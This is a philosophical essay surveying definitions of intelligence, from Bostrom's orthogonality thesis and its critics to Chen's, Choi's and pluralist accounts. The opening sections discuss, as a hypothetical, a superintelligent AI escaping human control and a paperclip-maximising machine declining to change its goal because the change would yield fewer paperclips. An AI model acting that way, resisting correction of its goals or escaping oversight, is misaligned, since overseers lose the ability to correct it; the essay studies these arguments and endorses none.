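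The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the narrower meaning of intelligence, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. The thesis is plausible in that sense, because a program that searches for the plan that makes the most paperclips could search just as well for the plan that makes the most staples if someone changed its goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal.

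Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival depends on two different meanings of intelligence. The premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control requires, they think, general intelligence of the kind people have. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill in choosing means. The premises cannot be combined unless they use the same meaning of intelligence, and Müller and Cannon argue that at least one of them is then false, since an agent with general intelligence could also reflect on its goals. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage.

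The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a reply the same year. The main difficulty for Müller and Cannon is that an agent can reflect on a goal without giving it up. A machine that wants paperclips can predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so by its present standard the change would be a mistake. The dispute depends on whether recognising that a goal is worthless is enough to make an agent stop wanting it. If so, general intelligence limits which goals an agent can keep; otherwise, the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence too. Philosophers disagree about whether such recognition is enough in the case of people, and defining intelligence cannot settle the question.

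### Three senses in *Superintelligence*

Another critic finds three senses of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

- the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do
- a single quantity that measures general mental effectiveness
- skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning

The critic argues that no single sense of intelligence makes every step of Bostrom's case plausible. Explosive self-improvement requires the second sense, because a quantity can grow in proportion to itself, while separate skills may have to improve one at a time. The claim that a superintelligent machine would excel at everything from hacking to social manipulation requires the first, since a good planner might be hopeless at conversation. The claim that it might pursue an absurd goal requires the third, because the full range of human abilities includes pondering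 moral dilemmas and questioning one's own desires.

One reply is that self-improvement doesn't require a single quantity, since a machine could improve several abilities at once. Another is that a few basic abilities might account for most of human reasoning. The critic answered that Bostrom needed evidence for this, and that neither human intelligence nor the history of AI suggested it. The history of AI now supports the critic less, because large language models have improved at many different tasks through much the same kind of training.

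Replies to the point about absurd goals resemble Häggström's. Many people who knew literature and moral philosophy well have had terrible aims, and being able to write about a moral dilemma does not guarantee caring how it ends. The paperclips also stand for any goal people would find alien, including goals with sophisticated reasons behind them.

The criticism shows that Bostrom needs an argument to move from one sense of intelligence to another. But a machine could have all three kinds of intelligence, so the ambiguity doesn't show that his conclusion is false. His supporters still have to explain why a machine with one kind would also have the other two.

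### Prediction with a benefit

Chen graded six kinds of definition by Carnap's criteria and placed Legg and Hutter's among those based on adapting to an environment. These definitions did well on simplicity but poorly on similarity to the everyday concept. Chen thought they apply to too many creatures and include too little about planning for the future.

Definitions based on prediction did better, but they ignore whether an agent uses its predictions. Two people may both predict rain, but only one may take an umbrella. A weather forecasting system also predicts rain, but few people would call it intelligent. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Benefiting requires an agent to think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest.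 One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out.

Chen's definition handles some of the counterexamples well. A tardigrade survives freezing without predicting anything, and the dull player gets no credit for surviving the gun. But the sensible player gets no credit in that round either, because the prediction was wrong and brought no benefit, so this definition too has to average over many cases.

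Chen admits that the definition is less simple than its rivals. A greater drawback is that "benefit" reintroduces the question of what counts as better. For example, whether observers call an animal's wound-licking intelligent will depend on whether they think it helps healing or causes infection. Chen accepts such subjectivity as part of the everyday concept. The definition also has no rule for comparing an excellent forecaster who rarely acts with a poor one who often profits.

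In January 2026 Chen concluded that the AI agents then in wide use were not intelligent, because they lacked either the ability to predict without an outside prompt or the ability to benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the TasteVal results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, since choosing a good experiment depends on predicting what it might show. If the model doesn't count as intelligent because it gained nothing for itself, then a doctor who works only for patients' benefit might not count either. Chen avoids that result for people by allowing them to value others' welfare, but it is unclear why a model's assigned task could not play the same role.

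### A definition without goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence without referring to goals. Choi starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that producing the right symbols is not enough for understanding. Choi considers what the rulebook must contain. Arithmetic has infinitely many questions, so a finite book cannot list all the answers and must contain a general method.

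To measure how far a system generalises, Choi defines its *intelligence density* as

log₂(number of independent outputs) / (length of the system's description in bits).

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. A multiplication table up to 10 × 10 has 100 entries and takes 700 bits at 7 bits per entry, so its density is about 0.01. Extending the table to 100 × 100 lowers the density to about 0.0002, if each entry still takes 7 bits. The method taught in schools takes about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.02 for two-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit ones. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit, and only memorises it if every answer needs more storage.

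This definition is exact, and it gives almost no intelligence to the enormous lookup machine that Block described. Legg and Hutter cannot rate the machine so low, because they judge only performance. They respond similarly to the Chinese room argument, saying that if understanding affects performance, their formula already counts it, and if it doesn't, it has no practical importance.

But Choi's definition also accepts systems that hardly anyone would call intelligent. A program that repeats whatever someone types has a fixed length and an unlimited number of independent outputs. If it is 80 bits long, its density is five times that of the multiplication method for numbers of the same length. Choi could correctly say that the program knows how to copy, but copying is a minor achievement.

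The definition also doesn't provide a useful ranking. The human brain has a low density because its description is so long, which Choi attributes to the many subjects it covers. The test for knowing depends on whether density keeps growing, however low it is, and both a brain and a method for adding numbers pass. So neither the density nor the test ranks a person above a pocket calculator.

Choi also keeps part of what the definition seems to drop, writing that in practice intelligence "gets tasks done correctly". The theory applies to subjects in which someone can specify what is correct, and it works well for arithmetic. To cover choosing a career or designing a city, where there are better and worse answers but no correct one, it would need the sort of ranking that means-end definitions use.

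### Whether there is one scale

All these definitions assume that "intelligence" names one kind of thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view realism. Realists think there is a single general capacity, which science can discover and which different systems can have more or less of. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular creature and its surroundings, and that ranking them on one scale makes no sense. Many researchers hold a view in between, such as believing in a general capacity but testing each skill separately.

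Pluralists give the example of desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would be more useful. Realists reply that both methods solve the same problem of finding a good path. Pluralists answer that "finding a good path" is a human description imposed on animals that are doing different things.

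I think the realists have the stronger argument here, because a description can come from people and still be accurate. An ant either gets home or it doesn't. But this shows only that we can compare creatures at one task. Combining tasks into a single score requires weights, and Oldenburg and colleagues point out that Legg and Hutter's formula assumes different environments can be compared in this way. Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal supports the pluralists on this point, since it means that without weights we can't rank any policy above another across the formula's environments.

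A related objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, under which, roughly, no method beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their formula, because it does not weight environments equally. This is correct, but it confirms how much the idea of general ability depends on the weights.

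Pluralism has a serious problem of its own, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every way of coping that suits a creature's surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from others. Pluralists, too, end up counting bacteria as intelligent. They could instead compare systems by how efficient, inventive or dangerous to others they are, but those comparisons wouldn't show which of two systems is more intelligent.

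Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations, which lets people use the word "intelligence" without believing in a single underlying essence. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and much else. One word can cover all these abilities because they usually go together. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, "strength" would be a useless concept.

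Mental abilities are also correlated with each other. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72. If the scores follow bell curves and two students are chosen at random, the one who did better in mathematics also did better on the verbal part about three times in four. The grip strengths of a person's two hands have an only slightly higher correlation, 0.76. Astral Codex Ten adds that people outdo chimpanzees on both parts of the test, and that GPT-4 outdid GPT-2 on both.

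This defence supports broad comparisons more than fine ones. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. The choice of weights can also be left open when one agent is better than another at almost everything people care about, because most sensible weights will rank it higher. If each is better at half of those things, the ranking depends on the weights.

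The correlations describe particular groups, however, and may not hold for new kinds of agent. A person who can multiply thousand-digit numbers is probably good at other mathematics, but a calculator isn't. Today's language models can do much more than a calculator, yet most of their errors in Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures that people find easy to read. The same score on a few tests may therefore predict much less about what a machine can do than about what a person can do.
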